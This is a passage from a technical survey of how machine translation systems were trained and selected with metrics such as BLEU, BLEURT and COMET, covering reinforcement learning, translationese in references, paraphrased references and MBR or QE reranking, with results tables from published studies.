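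In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two weaknesses of this method. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that during training the system always continues a correct beginning, because the earlier words come from the reference. In use it has to continue its own words, and one mistake can put it in a position it never encountered in training, so errors accumulate. The second is that training works word by word, while BLEU scores whole translations. Nothing in ordinary training teaches the system that "my teacher is very nice" is a smaller mistake than "teacher nice".

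An earlier remedy, Data as Demonstrator, let the system continue from its own words during training but kept the reference words as targets. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the system has written "I took a walk". The fifth reference word is "walk", so the system learns to write "walk" a second time.

Ranzato and colleagues scored the finished sentence with BLEU instead. They started from a system trained in the usual way, used BLEU to train only the last two or three words of each sentence, and gradually extended this to the whole sentence. On German–English subtitles of talks, BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73. Data as Demonstrator, which gave the system practice at continuing imperfect sentences but never used BLEU in training, reached 20.12 on the same test. Perhaps four-fifths of the gain therefore came from such practice and the rest from the metric.

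### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method that researchers had already used for phrase-based systems. The risk is the average loss of a system that picks its translations at random according to its own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{y}P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y,y^*)$$

Here *x* is the source sentence, *y* a possible translation, *y\** the reference and θ the system's parameters. The loss Δ is low when the metric score is high. For example, *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used one minus a smoothed BLEU score. Training adjusts θ to minimise the total risk over the training sentences.

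Suppose a system can translate "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" in only three ways, and the reference is "my teacher is nice". The probabilities below are made up, and the BLEU scores count single words and word pairs.

| Candidate | BLEU | Loss | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my teacher is nice | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| my teacher is kind | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
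| teacher is nice my | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The risk is 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.19 before training and 0.08 afterwards. Training raises the probability of candidates whose loss is below the current average, so most of the probability moves from "kind" to "nice". The scrambled candidate's loss starts just below the average, so its probability rises slightly at first, then falls once the average drops below 0.18.

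In the example, BLEU also wrongly ranks "my teacher is kind", a good translation, below a scrambled, ungrammatical one. If the system never produced "my teacher is nice", training would teach it to write the scrambled version.

A real system can write far too many sentences to add up. Shen and colleagues drew up to 100 translations from the system, added the reference, and calculated the risk over this sample *S* with adjusted probabilities:

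$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}P_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent α controls how much more weight the more probable translations get. At the chosen value of 0.005, the weights are nearly equal, and a translation 100,000 times as probable as another gets only about 6% more weight. The loss can be computed from any metric, and *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) later applied the method to neural metrics.

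For Chinese into English, BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five test sets. The gains were smaller for English into French (29.88 to 31.30) and English into German (16.45 to 18.02). The researchers suspected that Chinese benefited from having four references per sentence and being more distant from English.

They also had two people compare the Chinese system's translations of 100 sentences before and after the new training, without knowing which was which. One preferred the new version in 54% of cases and the old one in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%. For one sentence, the old system wrote "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", and the new one correctly wrote "two senate foreign policy assistants". This is the best evidence from the period that training on BLEU can help readers. But the test was small, and the starting system had plenty of room to improve,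 with BLEU scores within three points of a phrase-based system's.

The choice of training metric also mattered. When Shen and colleagues trained on the edit-counting metric TER, TER improved from 60.85 to 53.83 (lower is better), but BLEU fell slightly, and NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more credit for rarer word sequences, dropped from 8.26 to 6.02. Training on BLEU improved all three. Ranzato and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a headline-writing system on ROUGE, which in their version measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output. Its BLEU fell from 8.16 to 5.80. A rise in one metric while a held-out metric falls is a warning of over-optimisation, although no human judges checked these outputs.

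### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning pursues the same goal by trial and error. It treats the metric score as a reward *r(y)* and tries to raise the expected reward, which in the example is one minus the risk, or 0.81. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)=\sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

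The two sides are equal because the gradient of *P* is *P* times the gradient of log *P*. The right-hand side is an average over the system's own translations, so a single translation is enough for a rough estimate. The system writes one, the metric scores it, and the training software takes a small step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(r(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The step size is η, and *b* is a baseline, usually an average of earlier rewards. With a baseline of 0.81, the translation "my teacher is kind" gets 0.71 − 0.81 = −0.10, so the step makes it less probable. The translation "my teacher is nice" gets +0.19, so the step makes it more probable. Without a baseline, both steps would raise the probability of their translations, and the better one would end up more probable only because its steps were larger.

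Minimum risk training compares several translations at once, which makes its steps steadier, but it doesn't exactly maximise expected reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues constructed a one-parameter case in which expected reward is highest at 0.25, while minimum risk training with samples of two settles near 0.295. The reward drops only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.560, though they note that the two values could be arbitrarily far apart in other cases.

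### Google's test with human raters

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, tried reinforcement learning on a much stronger system. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so they used their own reward, GLEU, which pools all word sequences of up to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. This penalises translations that are too short, which have low recall, as well as those that are too long, which have low precision. They used 15 sampled translations to estimate the baseline, and stabilised training by giving the ordinary training objective a small weight alongside the reward.

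| BLEU on the test set | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| single system, before | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| single system, after | 39.92 | 24.60 |
| eight systems combined, before | 40.35 | 26.20 |
| eight systems combined, after | 41.16 | 26.30 |

French gained almost a point. The single German system scored slightly lower on the test set, even though its score on the development set had risen by about 0.4.

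Google's decoder could already provide some of the French gain through two simpler corrections, one for a bias towards short output and one that penalised untranslated source words. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0 with both corrections switched off, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 with them on. The researchers inferred that the reward had taught the system to cover the whole source sentence, a real improvement but one the decoder could largely provide.

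People fluent in both languages then rated French translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (the same meaning, with correct grammar). They saw four translations of each sentence side by side.

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
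| human | – | 4.82 |

BLEU had risen by 0.81, but the rating had not risen. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain might be too small for people to notice, and BLEU might not match quality as people perceive it. The table allows a rough check of the second reason. The phrase-based and neural systems differed by about 0.18 rating points for each BLEU point. At that rate, 0.81 BLEU points would correspond to about 0.14 rating points, a difference that a test of this size might miss. The result therefore doesn't show that training on BLEU made the French worse. Because the scale combines meaning and grammar, the test also could not have detected a gain in one that cancelled a loss in the other.

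Because of this doubt, Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data. Two years later, Wu, Tian and colleagues reported competitive results on three large translation tasks in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), but described the training as unstable and hard to get right. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, judged that reinforcement learning had difficulty improving on the stronger systems available by then.

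### Whether the reward does the work

Choshen and colleagues proposed that much of the gain was unrelated to BLEU. A trained system already concentrates its probability on a few words at each step. When it samples translations during training, it mostly draws those words, and any positive reward makes them even more probable. The team called this the peakiness effect.

Training on a reward can make a system's most probable word even more probable, even if every translation earns the same reward. Suppose a system gives "nice" a probability of 0.9 and the reward is always 1. Nine times out of ten the system draws "nice", and the training step raises that word's score a little. One time in ten it draws another word, and the step lowers the score of "nice" by nine times as much. In the long run these changes cancel out. But training rarely returns to the same source sentence and the same partial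 translation more than a few times, so in most cases the large decrease never happens.

One experiment started with a German–English system that had a BLEU score of 30.31. Training it with a reward based on BLEU raised the score to 30.73. Training the same initial system with a constant reward of 1 raised the score to 30.72, although the constant gave no information about which translations were better.

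Another argument was that training on the reward could do little for words the system ranked low. The system's first choice was right in about two-thirds of cases, and in about half of the rest, the right word ranked fourth or lower. In a simulation of a single word choice, 100,000 training steps could make the best word the first choice only if it had started in second place. If it had started lower than fourth, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. The real system behaved similarly. Training moved more of the right words from second place to first, but changed little else consistently near the top of the ranking.

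Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that Choshen and colleagues' system had little left to learn from the reward in this test, because it was trained further on the same data it had already learned from. Kiegeland and Kreutzer trained one German–English system on subtitles of talks and another on general WMT data, then trained both further with reinforcement learning on the talks.

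| BLEU on the talks | System trained on talks | System trained on WMT data |
|---|---|---|
| before | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| the same with a baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar text, no method gained much more than half a point. On unfamiliar text, minimum risk training gained 6.7 points, while the constant reward made the system worse with the usual step size and added only 0.09 points with a smaller one. Yet the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than the BLEU reward did, raising the average probability of the system's first choice by 115%, compared with 89% for plain policy gradient with BLEU. If sharpening produced the gains, the constant reward should have done best.

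Another of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's tests fits the sharpening account better. They changed how varied the system's samples were during training on unfamiliar text. BLEU was 23.82 with less variety, which made the distribution sharper, and 21.58 with more variety, which made it flatter. They attribute the difference to how much the system explored, since wide exploration helps little when a system knows the material badly.

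The reward clearly matters when a system has something new to learn from it. It is less clear whether it matters on familiar text, where a constant reward gained 0.41 points in one study and 0.01 in the other. Neither study included human evaluation of the translations. The large gains on unfamiliar text mainly show that training on BLEU can move a system towards the wording of that text. Ordinary training on the reference translations did this even better, reaching 29.38.

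### Why so little went wrong

These methods kept systems close to where they started. Ranzato and colleagues could not get reinforcement learning to work from an untrained system, so they had to start with an ordinarily trained one, which already wrote fairly fluent sentences. The reward then acted mostly on translations that this system was already likely to write. Shen and colleagues had added the reference translation to each set of sampled translations, but several later groups left it out because it could destabilise training.

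Google's mixed objective further restrained the system, since it still had to give the reference words a high probability. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) found that the best results required combining a whole-sentence objective with a word-by-word one. Developers also stopped training when BLEU on the development set stopped rising. The search by Smith and colleagues had no such restraints and gained 31 BLEU points, compared with about one for Google's French system.

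BLEU may have given some protection against added content, because text that is not in the reference lowers precision. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to translate subtitles with a learned reward, and the model began to add content that was not in the source. They retrained the reward model as the translations changed, and also had it predict BLEU, which made training more stable.

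Few researchers asked people about fluency, so the absence of visible damage is still weak evidence that it survived. In *Beyond BLEU* (2019), translators rated 200 sentences per language from systems trained with maximum likelihood, with BLEU, and with a score for similarity of meaning. The systems trained on similarity of meaning were rated highest in every language except Turkish, where the output often repeated itself. Turkish also had the lowest BLEU score, and the researchers suspected that their metric needed a better starting system. The translators rated only how much of the reference's information each translation conveyed, so they had no reason to mark down a complete but awkward sentence.

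## 2019–2026: natural translations that score lower

A system trained on BLEU learns to resemble its references, including whatever is unnatural in them. Professional translators tend to keep the source's sentence structure, choose literal equivalents and simplify. A metric that rewards closeness to their work also rewards these habits, so a system that writes more like a native author loses points. From 2019, several teams tested whether this explained why some better translations scored lower.

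### Translated German and original German

WMT's older test sets allowed a direct check, because researchers could score the same system against both translated and original German. In the English-to-German sets, about half of the sentences came from English news, and translators wrote the German references. The other half came from German news that translators had put into English. The system translated that English back into German, and the reference was the original German.

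Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, trained an automatic post-editor (APE), a program that rewrites another system's output. They machine-translated 216.5 million sentences of German news into English and back, then trained the model to recover each original sentence from its round-trip version, so it learned to turn machine-translated German into the German that journalists write. Crowd workers rated its output for fluency from one to five, and separately judged whether each sentence contradicted the source. The results below are for WMT's 2016 test set.

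| | Translated references | Original German references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, before and after post-editing | 38.2 → 32.2 | 29.9 → 35.7 |
| fluency, before and after | 4.49 → 4.59 | 4.65 → 4.77 |
| free of contradictions, before and after | 94.4% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 98.4% |
| fluency of the references | 4.67 | 4.85 |

Post-editing lowered BLEU by six points on the half of the data with translated German references and raised it by almost six on the half with original German references. Raters found the post-edited text slightly more fluent in both halves. They also rated the translators' German less fluent than the original German, but part of that gap may come from the content, since the two halves contain different articles.

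The fluency gains were only about a tenth of a point. With a stronger starting system, fluency on the half with translated references did not rise (4.64 before, 4.63 after), and BLEU dropped by 5.8 points. The safest conclusion is that BLEU heavily penalised text that readers found no worse.

The post-editor works without the English source, so it has to infer what a faulty sentence meant. It did this well when a system had translated "club", the weapon, as a club that people join. But raters only looked for contradictions, so they could have missed a lost detail.

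### The gain that BLEU missed

Back-translation lets an English-to-German system learn from text originally written in German. Developers train a second system in the reverse direction, use it to translate German text into English, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. The first system then learns to produce the original German from the machine-translated English.

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, noted that such a system ranked first with WMT's human judges in 2018 but sixth by BLEU. In 2019 another ranked first with the judges but eighth by BLEU. The Facebook team trained systems with and without back-translation and had professional translators rate how correct and complete the output was. The source texts in this table were originally written in the source language, so the references are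 translations. A rating of zero is average.

| | BLEU without | BLEU with | Rating without | Rating with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| German–English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| English–Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| Russian–English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Translators rated the systems that used back-translation higher in all four directions, but BLEU fell in three of the four. When the references were original text, back-translation raised BLEU by 5.7 to 10.1 points.

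Those large gains might have come from the system getting better at handling translated English. Back-translation trains a system on translated English, and when the reference is original German, the English input is also a translation. To check, Edunov and colleagues had translators turn German references back into English, so that each sentence had an original and a translated English version with the same German reference. Both systems scored higher on the translated version, by 6.0 BLEU points without back-translation and 6.9 with it. The 0.9-point difference is too small to account for the large gains.

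Native speakers also compared the outputs for fluency without seeing the source. They preferred back-translation by 50 votes to 33 for English–German, 37 to 21 for English–Russian and 28 to 16 for German–English. The samples were small, but all three differences were statistically significant.

To find out why BLEU did not reflect the improvement, the team trained a language model on each English–German system's output. They then measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts the next word, on other German text. Perplexity is lower when that text resembles the model's training text. On translators' German, it was almost the same for both models, 37.2 without back-translation and 36.8 with it. On original German, back-translation lowered it from 82.2 to 57.4. The output had moved closer to original German but stayed about as close to translators' German, the only similarity BLEU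 could measure here. Edunov and colleagues recommended reporting a language model's score alongside BLEU.

### Paraphrasing the references

If translated references cause the problem, rewriting them should help. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) asked linguists to paraphrase WMT's German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. They suggested starting the sentence at a different point, changing its structure and using synonyms. The ordinary reference for the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" keeps the English order, while one paraphrase says that the problems in Harlem's churches are making the bells fall silent.

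BLEU scores fell sharply because few four-word sequences still matched. The system that human judges had ranked first in 2019 dropped from 43.6 to 15.1. Its most frequent match with the ordinary references had been the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which any system can produce by copying the English sentence structure. The remaining matches were phrases such as "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

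BLEU scores were lower with paraphrased references, but they ranked systems more as human judges did. Kendall's τ measures this agreement as the share of system pairs that the metric and the judges put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the 22 English–German systems of 2019, paraphrasing raised τ from 0.72 to 0.79. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 86% to about 90%. For the 2018 systems, τ rose from 0.75 to 0.91. The improvement was clearest among the best systems. Among the judges' top seven, ordinary BLEU ranked their favourite sixth, while BLEU with paraphrased references put all seven in the judges' order, apart from ties.

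Paraphrased references also corrected the errors over post-editing and back-translation:

| | Plain system | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| human rating of accuracy | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, ordinary reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

A more natural style explains only part of the 2019 gain. A second ordinary translation, by different linguists, gave a τ of 0.76, and paraphrasing it raised τ only to 0.77. Using several references at once, a common remedy for BLEU's narrowness, worked no better than using a single paraphrased one. Paraphrased references also helped metrics that compare meanings. YiSi-1, which uses numerical representations of words, rose from a τ of 0.78 to 0.84, so translationese in the references affects more than the metrics that count matching words.

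Raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for accuracy than the references they came from, 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100. Some paraphrases probably lost meaning, but Freitag and colleagues suspected that raters also mark down a translation whose structure differs from the source, because it is harder to check. If so, neural metrics trained on such ratings could learn to score literal translations higher, and quality estimation would have the same bias even though it uses no reference.

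### Tuning to the paraphrases

Cer and colleagues had found with phrase-based systems that a metric can rank finished systems well and still be a poor target for optimisation. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) therefore built two English–German systems from the same components. They used ordinary BLEU to make each design decision for one system and paraphrased BLEU for the other. In the last step, each system chose among 50 candidate translations using 23 scores weighted by MERT. Linguists then compared the two systems' translations of 1,000 sentences.

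| | Tuned to ordinary BLEU | Tuned to paraphrased BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary BLEU | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| paraphrased BLEU | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| quality, from 0 to 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

A developer choosing by ordinary BLEU would have discarded the better system. For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the system tuned to ordinary BLEU wrote "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest", which describes tomorrow as a literal beast. The paraphrase-tuned system wrote "Morgen ist alles anders" ("everything will be different tomorrow"). However, its freer translations were sometimes wrong. Where the source said that 32% "supported such a run", it used a German word for an onslaught, while the literal version was right.

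Part of the difference came from ensembling, which here meant averaging the predictions of four models. Averaging favours wording that all the models agree on, which tends to be common and literal. Ensembling and the final choice among candidate translations together raised ordinary BLEU from 41.1 to 45.0, while paraphrased BLEU fell from 13.6 to 13.4. This looks like over-optimisation, but nobody rated the translations from before those two steps, so the steps may not have lowered quality.

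Overall quality rose along with fluency, which suggests that the system tuned to ordinary BLEU had not given up fluency for accuracy. It seems to have been some way short of the frontier, so a better target could improve both. However, the quality scale combined meaning with grammar, so a larger gain in grammar could have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

### Training on natural text

Another remedy is to change what the system learns to imitate. In *A Natural Diet*, Freitag, Vilar and colleagues (2022) sorted the training data by whether the target side looked original or translated. They trained one language model on German news and another on news machine-translated into German, then compared the probabilities the two models gave each sentence. This method classified about 90% of sentences in a test set correctly. In the largest parallel collection, with 54.7 million sentence pairs, only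 30% of the German sentences counted as natural.

The team kept the translated sentences because discarding them would have left the system with little training text on topics that matter mainly to English speakers. They put a tag before each source sentence to mark its German side as natural or translated, and trained the system on all the data. Adding the "natural" tag at translation time instructs the system to produce natural German.

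With that tag, average BLEU fell from 38.0 to 33.4 against translated references and rose from 37.0 to 38.0 against original German. Switching the same system to the "translated" tag brought its score against translated references back to 38.0, so a change of style moved that score by 4.6 points.

Native speakers who did not see the source preferred the natural version in 33.3% of cases and the ordinary system's version in 25.4%, with no preference in the rest. The gap was wider for German into English, at 44.6% to 26.1%.

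Professional translators then marked errors under MQM, where a lower score is better. For English into German, the overall score improved from 0.91 to 0.88. Minor errors fell from 395 to 275, mostly because of fewer awkward phrases and small mistranslations, but major errors rose from 113 to 132. For German into English, the score worsened from 0.49 to 0.55, and accuracy errors rose from 24 to 55. With the usual MQM weights, the penalty for accuracy in that direction increased from 84 to 147 points, while the total for everything else barely changed.

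One example suggests how a natural style can reduce accuracy. A German sentence says that someone was in Bielefeld two years ago, aged 14. The ordinary system wrote "there two years ago as a 14-year-old in Bielefeld". The natural version said he was "in Bielefeld, Germany two years ago when he was 14 years old". It added the country, as an English-language newspaper probably would, but the source did not name it. Freitag and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy acceptable for some uses, such as drafts for a human editor, who can correct a factual error more easily than a stilted style. They also hoped that better training methods would avoid it.

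### Lost lexical variety

Translationese also shows in vocabulary. In *Machine Translationese* (2021), Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam assembled several measures of this. The simplest is the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "My teacher is nice and my school is nice" has six different words out of nine, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, so they also include MTLD, the average length of a stretch of text over which the ratio stays above a fixed level. Others measure the share of very common words, the variety of grammatical forms of each word, and how often a text uses the most frequent of several synonyms.

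By these measures, machine translations were less varied than text written by people. As Freitag and colleagues point out, the 2021 study did not separate original text from human translation. *A Natural Diet* did, with these results for German:

| Text | Type–token ratio | MTLD | Use of the most frequent synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| original German | 0.155 | 170 | 71% |
| human translation | 0.118 | 148 | 75% |
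| ordinary system | 0.103 | 144 | 76% |
| system with "natural" tag | 0.110 | 156 | 74% |

On MTLD, a measure of lexical variety, human translations were only about 15% of the way from the ordinary system's output to original German text, while output produced with the "natural" tag was 47% of the way.

These percentages are rough because the original German covers different news stories from the translations. More variety is not always better, since random words would also score very well. For German into English, the ordinary system's type–token ratio was already higher than that of original English, so raising it would have made the output less natural.

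### When the reference is wrong

As systems improved, outright errors in the references began to matter too. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined WMT evaluations in which annotators marked errors in human references as they did for any other system. In 2022 and 2023, a reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no reference ranked first in any of three pairs. The Japanese–Chinese reference came second, the English–Spanish one eighth, and the two English–German ones sixth and ninth among 19 entries. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, although that range also reflects differences in how annotators worked.

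Kim and colleagues then tested whether metrics score a translation lower when the reference is faulty. They took 705 segments for each of three directions, English into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged the references in seven ways, such as adding typing errors, reversing a negation or replacing names. They scored each machine translation against both the clean and the damaged reference, and counted a metric as failing if the damaged reference gave the higher score.

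| Metric | Failures, average of seven kinds | Failures, names replaced | Failures, fewest names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 15% | 98% | 100% |
| BERTScore | 15% | 95% | 98% |
| UniTE | 12% | 65% | 77% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 8% | 27% | 38% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 7% | 23% | 30% |

The last two metrics, both recent neural models, failed to detect replaced names in about a quarter of cases, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects them is too strong. But both metrics did worse when only a few names had changed, and most real references with a wrong name contain just one. Replaced names also changed how chrF ordered up to eight of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems, and how the two best metrics ordered one to three pairs.

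The average rise of 43 points in chrF is hard to explain, because replacing a name in the reference should normally reduce its overlap with a correct translation. For chrF to rise that much, the damaged references would have to resemble the machine translations far more closely than the clean ones did. GPT-5.5, a language model, wrote the damaged references, so the rise may be a side effect of how it rewrote them.

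The effect of real errors in WMT's references is less clear. Kim and colleagues used xCOMET to score error-free English–German references against a second reference. The average score was 0.961 when the second reference was also error-free and 0.910 when it had errors. But COMETKiwi's average, which doesn't depend on the reference, also fell from 0.963 to 0.895 on the same segments, so the segments with faulty references were probably harder to begin with.

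REBEAL leaves out style because checking the source cannot settle whether a sentence is awkward, so it does not test the translationese explanation. It does show a limit of paraphrasing, because a linguist who faithfully rewrites a reference will also keep any wrong name in it. Once a system translates better than the person who wrote the reference, moving its output closer to that reference can damage meaning as well as style.

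### How much fluency better references could restore

The best estimate of how much literal style is avoidable comes from two English–German systems tuned to different references. When linguists preferred one system for fluency, they chose the paraphrase-tuned one 70% of the time. Much of the literal style of a strong system tuned to ordinary BLEU was therefore avoidable. The experiment did not compare the paraphrase-tuned system's output with text originally written in German, so it does not show how unnatural that output still was.

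Choosing more careful translators would probably achieve less than paraphrasing the references, because the vocabulary of ordinary human translation is far from that of original text. The evidence for paraphrasing and tagging comes from one group at Google and covers only German and English. Edunov and colleagues, an independent team, also studied Russian, but they did not change the references.

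Better references would not fix BLEU's weak control over word order, which led to the unreadable sentences that Smith and colleagues produced by raising BLEU directly. Paraphrasing the references might make this weakness worse, because fewer word pairs match and a translation breaks into more pieces that a program can rearrange without losing points. Freitag and colleagues had worried that paraphrased BLEU might reward poor translations. They did not run into the problem, but they adjusted only a few design choices and 23 weights. Training millions of parameters on paraphrased BLEU would be a much harsher test.

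Better references would not necessarily remove the loss of accuracy seen in German-into-English translation. *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) mentions a later method by Ploeger and colleagues, which chose the more natural of several candidate translations but considerably reduced general translation quality. Such losses may come from crude methods, or they may be unavoidable near the frontier, where Flamich and colleagues argue that accuracy and naturalness conflict even with ideal references.

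## 2021–2026: choosing translations by neural metric

Neural metrics can score freely worded translations highly, so optimising for one need not push a system towards the literal style that scores well on BLEU. From 2021, researchers used neural metrics to choose among many candidate translations from the same system. At first, professional translators rated the chosen translations well above the system's ordinary output. In a broader test in 2024, with a much stronger system, choosing by a single metric generally did not improve the translations, although metric scores still rose substantially.

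### Two ways to choose

Without a metric, a neural system usually searches for the translation it rates most probable. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, while beam search extends several promising partial translations in parallel. But probability is only a rough guide to quality. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, give the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search produced "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", which the system scored as far more probable than a human translator's "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'". A more thorough search doesn't help, because the most probable translation is often an empty string, as Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*.

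The alternative is to collect a set *C* of *N* candidates, often by letting the system pick each word at random according to its probabilities, and then to choose one with a metric. QE reranking scores each candidate *y* against the source *x*:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{QE}}=\arg\max_{y\in C}\ \text{QE}(x,y)$$

MBR decoding would ideally pick the candidate with the highest average score against all the references that human translators might write. In practice, the candidates serve as pseudo-references:

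$$\hat{y}_{\text{MBR}}=\arg\max_{y\in C}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'\in C}u(y,y')$$

Here *u* is the utility, the metric used for selection. The scores below are made up, for three candidate translations of "Meine Lehrerin ist nett":

| Candidate | Against "nice" | Against "kind" | Against "female" | MBR average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| my teacher is nice | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
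| my teacher is kind | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| my female teacher is nice | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

MBR chooses "my teacher is nice", the candidate most like the others. A QE metric that penalised omitting the teacher's sex would choose "my female teacher is nice". Favouring the consensus usually rules out odd one-off translations, but it also favours any mistake that most candidates share. If most candidates had translated "nett" as if it were "neu", MBR would choose "my teacher is new".

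QE reranking scores each candidate once, while MBR compares every candidate with every other. With 1,000 candidates, MBR needs about a million comparisons per sentence.

### Better ratings, lower BLEU

Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 candidates for each sentence of a WMT news test from a system with 375 million parameters, and ran MBR with several metrics in turn. Professional translators then marked errors under MQM, where a score of 1 means an average of one minor error per sentence. These are the results for English into German:

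| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Log probability | MQM error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.66 |
| human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.39 |

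MBR with either version of BLEURT reduced the error score by about a fifth, but BLEU fell by five to nine points. The translations it chose used different words and sentence structures from the beam search output, and the system gave them much lower probabilities. MBR with BLEU mostly chose translations close to the beam search output.

Accuracy and fluency improved together. Choosing translations with the newer version of BLEURT reduced major errors of awkward style from 66 to 46, major mistranslations from 70 to 58, and terms that did not suit the context from 151 to 98. Beam search had evidently left room to improve both. For German into English, beam search already had a very low error score of 0.35. Using BLEURT lowered it to 0.27, but this difference was not statistically significant.

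The table also shows an early sign of inflated scores. The newer BLEURT scored the translations chosen with it higher than the human translation, even though the human translation's error score was less than a quarter of theirs.

Fernandes and colleagues compared beam search with QE reranking and MBR on four datasets, using up to 200 candidates. In one variant, they combined several QE scores and set the weights with MERT, the method developers had used for phrase-based systems. Human assessors usually rated the translations chosen by metric above those from beam search, although the neural metrics did not always predict which method the assessors would prefer. With the larger systems, BLEU fell as the number of candidates grew, even where COMET showed large gains.

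### Higher scores, worse translations

Freitag and colleagues also tried a smaller system and two QE metrics. This time professional translators rated the English–German output from 0 to 6.

| Method | Score on the selecting metric, beam search → chosen | Human rating, beam search → chosen |
|---|---|---|
| large system, MBR with BLEURT | 71.6 → 79.0 | 4.47 → 4.67 |
| small system, MBR with BLEURT | 69.7 → 70.5 | 4.31 → 3.55 |
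| large system, reranking with COMET-QE (2020) | 36.0 → 60.6 | 4.47 → 4.05 |
| large system, reranking with COMET-QE (2021) | 10.9 → 12.8 | 4.47 → 3.44 |

In the last three rows, quality fell while the metric rose. The small system, with 93 million parameters, produced worse candidates. In combinations of the two systems, poor candidates reduced the BLEURT score more than poor pseudo-references did.

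QE reranking failed for a different reason. Some of the translations it chose contained serious errors or had nothing to do with the source. Among 1,000 random samples, some will be nonsense, and QE reranking will select a nonsensical sentence if the metric overrates it, which is another case of extremal Goodhart. MBR would give such a sentence a low score because it resembles none of the others. Later studies mostly used epsilon sampling, which excludes much of the nonsense by never drawing a word whose probability is below a small threshold, such as 0.02.

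### Wrong numbers and names

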